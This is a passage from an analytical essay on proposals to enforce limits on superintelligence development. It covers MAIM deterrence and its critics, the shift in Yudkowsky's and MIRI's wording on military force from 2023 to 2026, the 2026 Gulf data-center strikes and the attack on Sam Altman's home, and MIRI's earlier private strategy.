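so sabotage has to succeed more than 83% of the time. If winning is worth 1,000 points, it has to succeed more than 98% of the time. Rivals could make up for unreliable sabotage by threatening far greater damage. If failure cost the state 1,000 points as well, any chance above 50% would do. But they would then have to threaten much more than its data centers, and Abecassis considered that far more dangerous.

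He objected to how MAIM would work, and his remedy was to draw the red lines earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Governments would then use deterrent threats to prevent advanced AI altogether instead of waiting until it was nearly finished.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also concentrated on whether MAIM would work. They compared it with nuclear deterrence, in which a launch is unmistakable and the country under attack can be confident of retaliating. AI progress, by contrast, is gradual and partly hidden, and governments can rebuild data centers or move the work elsewhere. They also noted that the United States had said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, a risk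 the Chinese government would have to consider before sabotaging an American project.

They wrote that people regard launching missiles at data centers as "beyond the pale". They were describing current norms, which they expected to make governments reluctant to follow MAIM. They did not condemn such strikes themselves, and one alternative they outlined, which they acknowledged would be risky, was for the United States to promise massive retaliation against anyone who attacked its AI projects.

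The RAND Corporation, a research organisation with a long history of work on nuclear strategy, came closer to objecting to force itself. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, called the threat to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive", which sounds like an objection to its legitimacy. Their other arguments were practical, and Michael Mazarr repeated several of them in a later essay. He argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that neither would have good enough intelligence to justify a war. With each government watching the other for a danger nobody can define, the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

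In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr wanted the two countries to formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wanted the United States to hide, disperse and harden its AI infrastructure, roughly the opposite of what MAIM requires. He still called MAIM "compelling" and credited it with starting a necessary debate.

Critics also disagreed about takeoff speed. Abecassis worried that an intelligence recursion might be too fast for rivals to catch, whereas Mazarr expected superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, none of which would give one country absolute power. MAIM requires a takeoff slow enough for rivals to notice but fast enough to frighten them. Anyone who expects either extreme has a reason to reject MAIM, regardless of whether they think governments may bomb data centers.

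### The authors' reply

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a colleague at the Center for AI Safety, answered his critics on 22 September 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They wrote that RAND's complaint "mistakes self-defense for aggression". In their view, the state pursuing total dominance is the one acting unilaterally and coercively, and a rival that threatens its project is trying to preserve a balance of power.

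This answer is reasonable if the project really is a bid for dominance. But under MAIM, a rival attacks whenever it perceives an imminent threat, and no court or treaty body checks whether it is right. A government could misread an ordinary commercial training run, attack it, and sincerely call the attack self-defence. RAND's word "unilateral" applies to that decision even when the motive is defensive.

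Hendrycks and Khoja argued that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. They thought intelligence recursion was a clear enough line to start with, and that governments could refine it by talking to each other. They also cited projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act.

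Proponents of deterrence disputed the charge that sabotage only delays a project. They argued that even a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. It might also choose safer methods if rivals tied their threats to the riskiest ones. If it ignored every warning, rivals would at least know its intentions. These benefits are real but smaller than the original promise that no state would dare to attempt a monopoly.

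The two authors blamed many of the dangers their critics described on the race to superintelligence. They argued that rivals would spy, misjudge each other and perhaps attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. This answers some of the complaints about escalation, but not Mazarr's worry that an official doctrine of preemption would make both sides quicker to attack.

Hendrycks was still discussing physical attacks after six months of criticism. He and Khoja pointed out that data centers are too large and give off too much heat to be put underground easily, which leaves them open to conventional weapons. They admitted that building superintelligence is "not yet widely viewed as a grave escalation", but expected norms to change as officials came to understand the danger. They noted that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930.

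They published the reply in *AI Frontiers*, a magazine that Hendrycks edits and his center funds. The magazine had also printed a guest critique that August, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), which argued that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than Hendrycks and colleagues had acknowledged.

### Predicting force and recommending it

Yudkowsky clearly recommended force against a data center that broke the rules. Wildeford and Delaney found it hard to tell whether Hendrycks and colleagues were predicting that states would sabotage each other or recommending it. A defender of the paper, commenting beneath Wildeford and Delaney's essay, conceded that this "could have been clearer". The defender thought that states already have the ability and the motive to cripple each other's projects, and that they should work to keep those projects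 vulnerable.

By the time Delaney reviewed the whole debate in December 2025, he had concluded that the paper made both claims. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimated the first one by multiplying three probabilities. He gave a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gave a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war:

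0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25%

Delaney thought that whether anyone should want this outcome depended on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to solve alignment without extra time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China.

His list of things China might do also included measures much harsher than an airstrike, such as assassinating leading AI researchers and setting off nuclear weapons high above the United States to destroy electronics. He recommended none of them, and he thought China less likely to take the more extreme ones. In a footnote he added that the United States might mistake a conventional Chinese missile for a nuclear one, since China's long-range missiles apparently can't signal the difference. Readers are unlikely to mistake such possibilities for demands when an analyst presents them as forecasts.

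Readers responded calmly to his review. One put the chance of low-level Chinese sabotage at about 95% and the chance of direct strikes at about 20%, partly because norms against conflict between great powers are hard to change. Another doubted that elderly Communist Party leaders would believe in superintelligence firmly enough to risk a war.

Hendrycks and colleagues did recommend threats, if not strikes. In the week they released the paper, they summarised it for general readers in TIME, which had published Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* urges the United States to make clear that a rival's destabilising AI project "will provoke retaliation". The strategy is the same as in the longer paper for specialists, but the article is milder. It mentions cyberattacks on data centers but no airstrikes, while the paper includes physical attacks. Hendrycks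 and colleagues may have feared the reaction that Yudkowsky got, or they may have lacked space for a measure they considered unlikely to be necessary.

### Comparing 2023 with 2025

The two proposals differ in so many ways that it is hard to say why the second had a politer reception.

| | Yudkowsky, March 2023 | Hendrycks and colleagues, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Co-founder of a small AI safety nonprofit | Head of an AI safety nonprofit, with two well-known technology executives |
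| Main audience | General readers | Officials and security specialists |
| Vocabulary | Shutdown, airstrike, nuclear exchange | Deterrence, sabotage, escalation |
| Timing | Two weeks after GPT-4 | Two months after the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 |
| Legal basis | A treaty, enforced against outsiders too | No treaty required; Hendrycks later argued self-defence |
| Role of force | Recommended if a country breaks the rule | Strikes predicted, threats recommended |

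Readers objected to Yudkowsky's treaty on legal grounds. Surprisingly, MAIM's main critics seldom raised international law, even though MAIM needs no treaty. If legitimacy had decided how the proposals were received, MAIM should have been received worse. Security specialists may find a proposal that starts from states threatening each other more familiar than one that starts from a worldwide ban.

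The LessWrong participant who wanted more practical detail in Yudkowsky's article also thought it should have included an escalation ladder. The participant found the article "not too different" from one if you ignored enough detail, and thought a ladder would have shown neutral readers that Yudkowsky understood how much he was asking for. An earlier critic had complained more strongly that the 2023 proposal was too vague to judge, and thought Yudkowsky should have worked out a detailed version with AI policy experts before making an emotional appeal to millions of people.

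The suggestion is plausible, because a ladder would have made the airstrike look like a last resort, after sanctions and cyberattacks. The reception of MAIM also suggests that detail gives critics something to examine besides the author's character, since Abecassis could criticize the proposal condition by condition. But the detail did not persuade Abecassis, Wildeford, Delaney or Mazarr. More detail might have made the debate over Yudkowsky's proposal more technical without winning him more agreement. It would also have taken up space in a magazine article whose main purpose was to convince readers that they were in danger.

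Two cases can't show how much of the difference came from framing, because they also differed in author, date and critics. Schmidt's name alone might have been enough to get a respectful hearing for a proposal that used the word "airstrike". The date could matter just as much, because by 2025 many more people took the danger from AI seriously. Much of the hostility in 2023 came from journalists writing for the public, while the fullest responses to MAIM came from researchers whose job is to assess strategy.

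Researchers could separate the influence of the author from that of the wording by showing officials four versions of one proposal, pairing each author's name with each vocabulary. If officials preferred the deterrence vocabulary under both names, framing would be part of the explanation. If only the name affected their reactions, Yudkowsky could have gained little by writing differently.

### The strikes in the Gulf

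According to X-Risk Daily's *Iran Strikes AWS Data Centres, Establishing Cloud Infrastructure as Legitimate Military Target* (2026), Iranian forces used Shahed drones on 1 March 2026 to strike two data centers in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. An attack also hit a commercial data center in Bahrain. X-Risk Daily is a newsletter that software compiles from other publications, so its brief account is weaker evidence than a report by an established news organisation.

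The headline's claim about legitimacy goes too far, because Iran's willingness to attack a commercial data center doesn't make the target lawful. The strikes also fit neither proposal well. Iran was not enforcing a compute limit, and nothing in the newsletter suggests that Iran was trying to stop a bid for AI dominance. The same issue reported Iranian threats against American sites, so the attacks look more like part of an ordinary conflict whose targets included data centers.

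Iran's strikes bear on the claim that firing missiles at data centers is unacceptable, since at least one government was evidently willing to attack them with drones. They are much weaker evidence about whether MAIM would work. Damaging three sites in two small countries is far easier than disabling hundreds of targets in the United States or China, and neither country Iran struck has nuclear weapons.

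There is little sign so far that the Gulf strikes changed how strategists write about such targets. Eight weeks later, RAND published *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), which proposed deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. David Frelinger and Karl Mueller had also co-written RAND's 2025 critique of MAIM. Their proposal may not be a response to the strikes, because Mazarr had recommended hardening and dispersing data centers before they happened. In an April 2026 essay, Yudkowsky defended conventional strikes as a last resort, as he had since 2023. A new judgement from Delaney would be a better test, because it could be compared directly with his December 2025 view that such strikes were "far outside the current Overton window".

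## How has the wording of enforcement changed since 2023?

Yudkowsky's 2023 piece in *TIME* called for airstrikes in a single sentence. In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a draft treaty with a nine-paragraph article on the use of force, which set conditions on it and gave it a new name. Other advocates of a halt also kept force in their proposals, but sometimes described it more mildly.

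### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They did not soften their account of the danger, and Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* credited them with "new heights of unambivalence". They were more guarded about enforcement in *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page of the book's online supplement.

Yudkowsky and Soares argued that most countries would not need to be forced to comply with a ban. They wrote that people who expect some country to defy one are imagining leaders who see a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. A reckless government might take that bet. But Yudkowsky and Soares think building a superintelligence with anything like present methods is suicide, so a government that understood this would have no reason to cheat.

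They wanted the major powers to warn any government that did not understand. If it continued despite international pressure, "the use of military force by signatory nations may be required". They accepted that this could lead to war if the other country escalated.

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky told governments to be willing to destroy a rogue data center. In the supplement, he and Soares wrote only about what might become necessary, and mentioned neither data centers nor airstrikes. But they cited the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent, so readers who remember it will still picture bombs. Like the attack on Osirak, the example shows that governments sometimes carry out such attacks, but not that they have a right to do so.

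One critic complained that the book's proposed treaty was far too weak, rather than too violent, for the danger the book described. The critic argued that anyone who took the danger seriously would have to consider something like a world government, but admitted having no workable alternative.

### Nine paragraphs on force

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposed a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

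The limit on chips is meant to make small hidden projects too slow to matter. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at most, so to reach the banned amount they would need

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds

or two years of running at full speed. A project that hoped to finish sooner would need a larger cluster, which governments could more easily find and, if necessary, destroy.

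Article XII covers what Scher and colleagues call "Protective Actions". Any party to the treaty may take them against a state or other actor, signatory or not, if there is credible evidence that the target is trying to build a superintelligence or is about to. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the party must try other measures first, such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It may then sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips, or take "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware".

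The article also bars the attacker from using the operation to annex territory or change a government, and requires it to limit harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The attacker must publish a statement that names the target, explains the purpose and gives the conditions for stopping. The other parties promise not to retaliate, and the coalition's Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

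Some of these rules address complaints about the 2023 article. One critic had asked who could be trusted to identify a rogue data center correctly. Under the draft, a government that suspects another party can demand an explanation, which is due within five days. The Executive Council can also order an inspection, and the host country must open the site within 24 hours. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines because they hoped governments would wait for a ruling before attacking. They conceded that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its security.

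The review is weaker than it looks because the Council would at first consist only of the United States and China and would need consensus for any decision to act. If that rule covers findings about past strikes, either country could block a finding against itself. The draft also gives governments more freedom than Yudkowsky's article did in one respect. He wrote about allied countries acting together, whereas Article XII would let a single party strike without the Council's permission.

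Another clause widens the range of possible targets. The coalition will assume that anyone who trains an AI beyond the limits without authorisation is trying to build a superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the proposed ceiling. A government that repeated that training run without permission could become a lawful target even if it only wanted a better chatbot, although the attacker would still have to show that force was necessary and proportionate. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses that need further study.

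The legal objection from 2023 remains, because Scher and colleagues rely on self-defence. They cite Article 51 of the UN Charter and argue that the speed of AI may require a state to act first. But Article 51 refers to self-defence when an armed attack occurs, and lawyers have long disputed how far it permits a state to strike first. Countries that sign the treaty can agree on a broad reading among themselves, but they can't impose it on a country that refuses to sign, and that country won't have promised not to retaliate. A country that signs and later leaves must give a year's notice, surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and accept that it can still be attacked if it later tries to build a superintelligence.

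How blunt the proposal seems depends on how much of it one reads. Near the front, Scher and colleagues wrote that after sanctions, countries could turn to "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede ASI [artificial superintelligence] development". The relevant article of the draft agreement names military action. The statement that "narrowly targeted airstrikes" should always be a last resort appears only in their notes on that article. A footnote to the draft's first article calls a superintelligence built by a non-signatory "comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange". In 2023, Yudkowsky had ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing such an exchange.

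"Protective Actions" is plainly a gentler name for measures that include bombing, though Scher and colleagues wrote the bombing into their treaty openly and explained why. They noted that similar treaties often leave force implicit, but theirs depends on deterrence, which works better when everyone knows what will happen. Stating the power openly also let them limit it.

Advocates who write for the public can leave more unsaid. *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, by the advocacy group ControlAI, called for an international "trust, but verify" regime to enforce a ban on superintelligence. The phrase covers how governments would detect a violation but not how they would respond to one.

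### Yudkowsky's wording in 2026

Yudkowsky went back to plainer language in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. In his example of an unmonitored North Korean data center, the treaty powers would warn that they would destroy the site "by conventional weapons" if it stayed open. He doubted that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons.

He said he had mentioned airstrikes in 2023 because some treaties exist only on paper, and he wanted readers to know that this one had to be enforced. He also expected critics to call him naive if he left enforcement out. *TIME* had given him one day to write the article, but he thought he had worded the sentence about airstrikes carefully. He complained that opponents had since invented quotations in which he called for "bombing" or "nuking" data centers.

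He also repeated his 2023 argument that unclear threats can start wars, and suggested that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he had read Britain's polite diplomatic warnings himself and mistaken them for weakness. A reader replied that Hitler had relied on his foreign minister, Joachim von Ribbentrop, who was convinced that the British were bluffing and had the embassy in London supply translations from newspapers that favoured appeasement. If the reader is right, clearer wording might not have helped much, because Hitler's advisers were telling him not to believe the threat.

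The four proposals compare as follows:

| | Who may use force | Against whom | What comes first | Term used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *TIME*, 2023 | Allied governments | A country outside the agreement | Intelligence about a GPU cluster | "airstrike" |
| Book supplement, 2025 | Signatory nations | Any state that presses ahead | Warnings and international pressure | "military force" |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | Any party, even alone | Any state or other actor, signatory or not | Sanctions and similar measures, except in emergencies | "Protective Actions" |
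| Yudkowsky's essay, 2026 | The treaty powers | A country with an unmonitored data center | Diplomacy and a clear warning | "conventional weapons" |

All of these writers' proposals still include force. Scher and colleagues added procedures that limit its use and gave it a different name, while Yudkowsky and Soares used a more general term for it. At least some of the change is due to format, since a treaty needs procedures that a magazine article has no room for.

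### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Yudkowsky posted his essay three days after an attack that revived the argument about his 2023 article. On 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It briefly set fire to a gate but injured nobody, according to SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House* (2026). Authorities say that less than an hour later the same man threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters, where police arrested him.

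State prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026) gives the possible state sentence as 19 years to life. Federal prosecutors added charges of possessing an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10 years, and destroying property with explosives, which carries up to 20. He pleaded not guilty in state court on 5 May, and the judge granted his lawyer's request for a mental health evaluation.

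On 8 July the judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The state case was still at an early stage, because a judge uses that hearing to decide whether prosecutors have enough evidence for a trial.

The prosecution and defense describe the motive for the attack on Sam Altman's house differently. The federal prosecutor, Craig Missakian, promised to treat the attack as domestic terrorism, according to Infobae's *El sospechoso del ataque en la casa de Sam Altman* (2026). The public defender, Diamond Ward, called it a property crime at most, as reported in El Nuevo Día's *Acusado de atacar la casa del CEO de OpenAI* (2026). She later told reporters that her client had publicly supported peaceful measures against AI and had acted during a mental health crisis, without wanting to hurt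 anyone. According to court filings, he wrote that AI was a danger to humanity.

Some accounts mention a second attack, a shooting at or near Altman's home within days of the first. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, called it a copycat act but was unsure how much reporters had established. Without a known motive, the shooting isn't evidence about anyone's rhetoric.

### The suspect and PauseAI

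Shapira, a member of PauseAI, said that the suspect had joined the group's Discord server and written about 30 messages. In some of them he apparently hinted that he might take matters into his own hands. Shapira said other members told the suspect, "No, that's not what we do." Shapira was speaking from memory and had an interest in defending the group. A commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* had heard that PauseAI and Stop AI, another protest group, had both rejected the suspect's interest in violence, but this is hearsay.

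If these accounts are right, the suspect was on the edge of the movement and found no support there for an attack. Opponents still treated the suspect's Discord membership as proof of a connection. Shapira writes in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* that Marc Andreessen, the investor who attacked the AI safety movement in 2023, was among those who posted such comments.

### The charge against Yudkowsky, and the reply

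Shapira invited people who blamed Yudkowsky to debate him. One was John Alioto, an AI engineer who had worked at Microsoft and Google. Shapira introduced him as arguing that the *TIME* passage was violent rhetoric that had helped create the situation. Alioto was milder in his opening remarks, saying that it made no sense to hold Shapira responsible for other people's crimes and that he had not come to assign blame.

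Steven Balik, an activist investor who debated Shapira the same week, called Yudkowsky an "esoterrorist", a word he coined for an esoteric terrorist. He justified it by saying that Yudkowsky had mentioned airstrikes. He also thought Yudkowsky was mostly "full of hot air". He blamed much of the public anger on AI companies, which he thought had talked too mystically about their products and too little about who would benefit.

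Shapira replied that any enforceable rule eventually depends on force. He accepted that he was calling for violence as a last resort, if a government broke an established treaty, but denied calling for lawless violence. He described the target as a "violator" of a democratically adopted treaty, and Alioto objected that this misstated Yudkowsky's position.

Yudkowsky's text supports Alioto on one point. It refers to "a country outside the agreement", and a country that never signed a treaty can't violate it. Shapira's comparison with ordinary law enforcement therefore fits a cheating signatory much better than a country that stayed out. The 2025 draft has the same problem, because Article XII applies to both signatories and non-signatories.

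Still, the objection concerns what governments may do to each other. Whichever side is right about treaties, a person who attacks a house has no government's authority. Yudkowsky's idea of lawful force also requires a rule that others can know and follow, and someone who privately decides that an executive deserves to die provides none. A published limit of 10²⁴ FLOP meets this requirement because a government can read it and stay below it, though the coalition could later lower the limit.

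One commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, who lives in Russia, at first found the distinction between lawful and unlawful force surprisingly unintuitive. The commenter said Russian laws are so broad that everyone breaks some of them, so officials can punish whomever they like. This weakens any claim that state force is always predictable, but it does not make private attacks more predictable.

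Yudkowsky also argued that private violence could not achieve its purpose. If an attacker removed 5% of AI research, he wrote, humanity would not suffer 5% fewer deaths, because everyone would still die a little later. He compared attacking an AI company to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which is useless however desperate the parent is. One reader thought this comparison would not persuade the people who most needed persuading, because someone who attacks an AI executive believes the executive is helping to cause the disaster, whereas nobody thinks puppies cause cancer. The reader suggested comparing the attacker to a campaigner against cancer who bombs nuclear power plants.

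Another reader worried that most people want to hear that terrorism is wrong, and that a long explanation of why it would not work makes them wonder what the speaker would do if it did. Yudkowsky had reportedly answered that suspicion on Twitter by linking to his older essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. The concern is still reasonable, because a practical argument may do less than a short moral one for the reputation of a movement accused of encouraging violence, even when both are sincere.

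### "Strong deterrent" or "airstrikes"?

The debate with Alioto was partly about whether Yudkowsky should have written "strong deterrent" instead of "airstrikes". The milder phrase would have given headline writers less material. It might also have kept the article from becoming known mainly for one sentence, which Shapira thought had happened.

The phrase "strong deterrent" is vague. One government might take it to mean trade sanctions, while another might take it as a nuclear threat, since British politicians routinely call their nuclear weapons "the deterrent". Yudkowsky had spent much of 2023 denying that he wanted nuclear strikes, and a vaguer phrase could have made those denials harder.

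But his argument about misunderstandings between governments applies mostly to treaties and diplomatic messages. North Korea would not rely on a magazine to find out what the United States intended. A magazine article could be less specific, as long as readers still learned that the ban might require military force. The 2025 draft comes close to a compromise by putting a mild heading above an explicit list of what it covers. In an article, the phrase "a strong deterrent, including conventional military force as a last resort" would be a similar compromise.

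Different wording would not have satisfied everyone. Alioto and Shapira also discussed the lack of exceptions for non-signatories, allies and civilians. Scher and colleagues later added some protection for civilians but no exception for countries that refuse to join, so anyone who thinks governments have no right to attack those countries will object whichever phrase is used.

### What would show that the passage caused the attack?

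The claim that fear of extinction contributed to the attack is easy to confuse with the claim that Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes did. If only the first is true, deleting the sentence would have made no difference to the attack.

The court filings suggest that fear of extinction motivated the attack. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) notes that the suspect had told podcast reporters beforehand that AI would probably end the human race. He could have picked up that belief from many people, including Altman, who wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

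To connect the attack to the passage, an investigator would need evidence that the suspect had read it before he decided to act. Messages or notes might show whether he took it as permission for private violence. Even then, he might have acted without it, given his reported mental health crisis and everything else he had read. The *TIME* article was three years old by then, and Altman himself suggested that a critical profile in *The New Yorker*, published days before the attack, might have played a role.

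Counting attacks would not settle the matter either. Suppose that we would expect one such attack in three years without the passage, and two with it. If attacks are independent of each other, the chance of seeing exactly one is

without the passage: e⁻¹ ≈ 37%

with the passage: 2e⁻² ≈ 27%

These rates are invented, but they show that a single attack would be weak evidence of whether a sentence was harmless or doubled the danger. The case against the passage therefore depends on what the suspect read and how he understood it, and nobody in these debates produced evidence of either.

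### Should people speak less apocalyptically?

Abrams argued in July 2026 that talk of an approaching apocalypse makes people more willing to take risks and to support extreme action. She did not mention airstrikes. She addressed AI executives more than activists, and quoted warnings from Altman and Elon Musk. She drew parallels to the Islamic State, to white supremacists who want to hasten society's collapse, and to Theodore Kaczynski, who bombed people for nearly 20 years in the hope of bringing down modern technology. She also cited the Zizians, a small group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat and embraced violence.

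These cases show that some violent people hold apocalyptic beliefs, but not how often such beliefs lead to violence. Abrams cited a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans thought they were living in the end times. Almost none of them attack anyone, so the belief can be at most a small part of the explanation. She also stated as fact that the suspect's mindset "led him" to attack Altman, though his lawyers dispute this.

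Her advice is harder to follow than it sounds. She wanted industry leaders to be open about the risks of AI while avoiding "doomerism", and to rely on facts instead of fear. An executive who thinks there is a 10% chance of human extinction can leave out apocalyptic metaphors, but the number is frightening by itself. For advocates of a halt, the advice also conflicts with MIRI's policy of speaking bluntly.

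Yudkowsky rejected the idea that people should keep quiet in case somebody unstable is listening. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he applied this even to journalism critical of AI executives. He argued that the public's need for such journalism outweighed the risk of how one person might react. He also repeated his case for destroying an illegal data center and referred readers to MIRI's draft treaty, so the attack had not led him to withdraw either.

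In publicly condemning the attack, PauseAI restated a norm that, according to Shapira, its members had already explained to the suspect. Neither Shapira nor Yudkowsky described a new rule for members or a change in how moderators handle threats. Such a change would be more useful than another disavowal, because the suspect seems to have hinted at his intentions where others could read them.

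## Did private plans change, and was reputation the reason?

The attack on Altman's house did not lead Yudkowsky to change his plan, but MIRI had already made a large change to its own. In 2017 its leaders thought a good future would most likely depend on a careful developer using an AGI to end the danger. By 2023 they wanted governments to stop anyone from building AGI.

Fear of criticism could explain this, but so could several other things. MIRI's leaders might have accepted that no developer has the right to act alone, or come to expect a slower takeoff that would give governments time to respond. Their research might have failed, leaving the old plan without the technology it needed. Or politicians might have become willing to listen. These explanations predict different evidence:

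| Explanation | When the plan should change | What private documents should show | What the group should give as its reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputational caution | After criticism, or when criticism looks likely | Worry about funders, partners or the press | Probably something else |
| Legitimacy objection | After a persuasive argument about rights or consent | Debate about who is entitled to act | No developer has the right to do this |
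| Slower expected takeoff | After evidence that AI will improve gradually | Forecasts of a longer climb from human level | Governments will have time |
| Technical failure | After research disappoints | Poor results and departing researchers | Nobody knows how to align the AGI the plan needs |
| New political openings | After officials or voters become receptive | Policy meetings and policy hires | Governments might now agree |

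A group may change its plan for more than one reason. Reputational caution is the hardest to test, because a group that changed its plan to protect its image would have reason to give another explanation. But if every other stated reason were treated as a cover story, the reputational explanation would be impossible to disprove. It needs its own evidence, such as a change that closely follows criticism or a private memo about nervous donors.

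MIRI is the best-documented case. Its plans for its own staff were separate from its views about what AGI developers or governments should do, so it could give up one without the other.

### What MIRI kept private

MIRI began keeping more of its research private in 2017. Its *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported that senior staff expected AGI sooner than they had before, though they still gave a medium-to-high chance that nobody would have built it by 2035. Expecting AGI sooner does not imply that MIRI expected a slower takeoff.

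Staff planned to explore new research directions and keep the work private at least until late 2017. They worried that publishing it might help others build AGI slightly sooner, and they wanted researchers to think without having to weigh the dangers of each new result.

A year later MIRI extended the policy to most of its research. In *2018 Update*, Soares (2018) gave similar reasons and added that half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders. He had noticed that researchers, himself included, shied away from ideas that might prove dangerous to share, and that they thought more freely at closed retreats. He also said it is distracting to wonder how one's research will look to other people. This concern was about outside opinion of technical work, and he did not mention reactions to the use of force.

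Soares expected secrecy to make hiring harder, reduce useful feedback, and leave donors less able to judge MIRI's work. It would be odd for a group to accept these drawbacks if it cared mainly about its reputation. Other developers were also considering secrecy. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) noted that OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

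MIRI's private research was mostly a search for new ways of building AI. Modern systems learn by gradient descent, which makes a huge number of small corrections to a network until it performs well, but the resulting network is hard to understand. MIRI wanted an alternative that researchers could understand from the start. Its staff kept the technical details private, but that is no reason to suspect a hidden plan to disable other people's hardware.

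MIRI's caution about discussing strategy publicly is more relevant. In the outline it published with its 2017 fundraiser, MIRI called for a "strategically adequate" project, one careful enough to be trusted with an AGI, and promised to explain the criteria later. When a reader eventually asked what had happened to the explanation, MIRI answered that some of these topics were "reasonably sensitive" and that staff had repeatedly failed to word their thoughts in a way they felt comfortable publishing.

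This is direct evidence that caution affected what MIRI published, though MIRI did not say why the topics were sensitive. It may have feared a public backlash, offending AI companies, or giving somebody a dangerous idea. The exchange appeared beneath MIRI's clarification that the outline was not its own plan to build an AGI. MIRI's role was to research the problem so that future developers could choose designs that are easier to align. The unpublished material was therefore mainly about what other people should do.

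### The private version

Part of that material is now public. In November 2017, within weeks of the outline, an AI researcher asked Yudkowsky to list the qualities of a good AGI project. Yudkowsky replied in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* with nearly the same list as the outline, including trustworthy command, strong security and a commitment to the common good. He explained it much more bluntly than the outline did.

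He used "trustworthy command" to mean, among other things, that a company's board would not object to the technical leaders having a way to erase the AI if the board suddenly decided to publish it. He also doubted that any new project would take alignment seriously enough unless it trusted him or Soares, although he made a partial exception for the researcher Paul Christiano.

He predicted that whoever ran the first AGI would become a "central veto authority". He expected that AGI to be too limited to defend the world against a true superintelligence, so its operators would have to keep watching everyone else and have the power to stop any use of AGI that might destroy the world. Even a project to increase human intelligence with an AGI's help would need their consent. The public outline had described the same years as a "stable period" in which humanity could work out what it wanted, and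 few readers would have guessed from that phrase that one group might hold a veto over the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky did not say how the operators would enforce their veto, and he did not mention destroying GPUs. But a veto over unwilling governments would require some form of compulsion. The private version therefore involved much more concentrated power than the public wording suggested. In both versions, though, the basic plan was for a careful project to get far enough ahead to build a minimal AGI and use it to keep the next project from destroying the world.

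He considered legitimacy only briefly. He feared that somebody on Earth might decide, or vote, that digital copies of human minds were not people. He thought it would be self-defeating to defend their exclusion in the name of democracy if such minds later made up almost the whole population. This does not answer the objection that people alive now never agreed to the veto.

Six years before he was asking governments to take charge, he had practical doubts about involving them. He thought it would be excellent if a country such as Iceland came to understand the danger and protected a project, but that trying to arrange this would probably make things worse by encouraging the wrong attitude. He also opposed trying to create a single global project, because he feared that it would answer to the wrong people and that the attempt would only produce a more dangerous competitor.

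The document appeared on LessWrong under Yudkowsky's name on 30 May 2022, six days before *AGI Ruin*. The person who posted it for him, apparently Bensinger, explained that MIRI's staff had wanted to release it for years but had never written a revision they liked. They instead published a lightly edited version of the original. MIRI had become less sure which technical path to take and thought candid discussion would help. Yudkowsky and Soares also had more time to share their views because they were no longer concentrating on their own alignment research.

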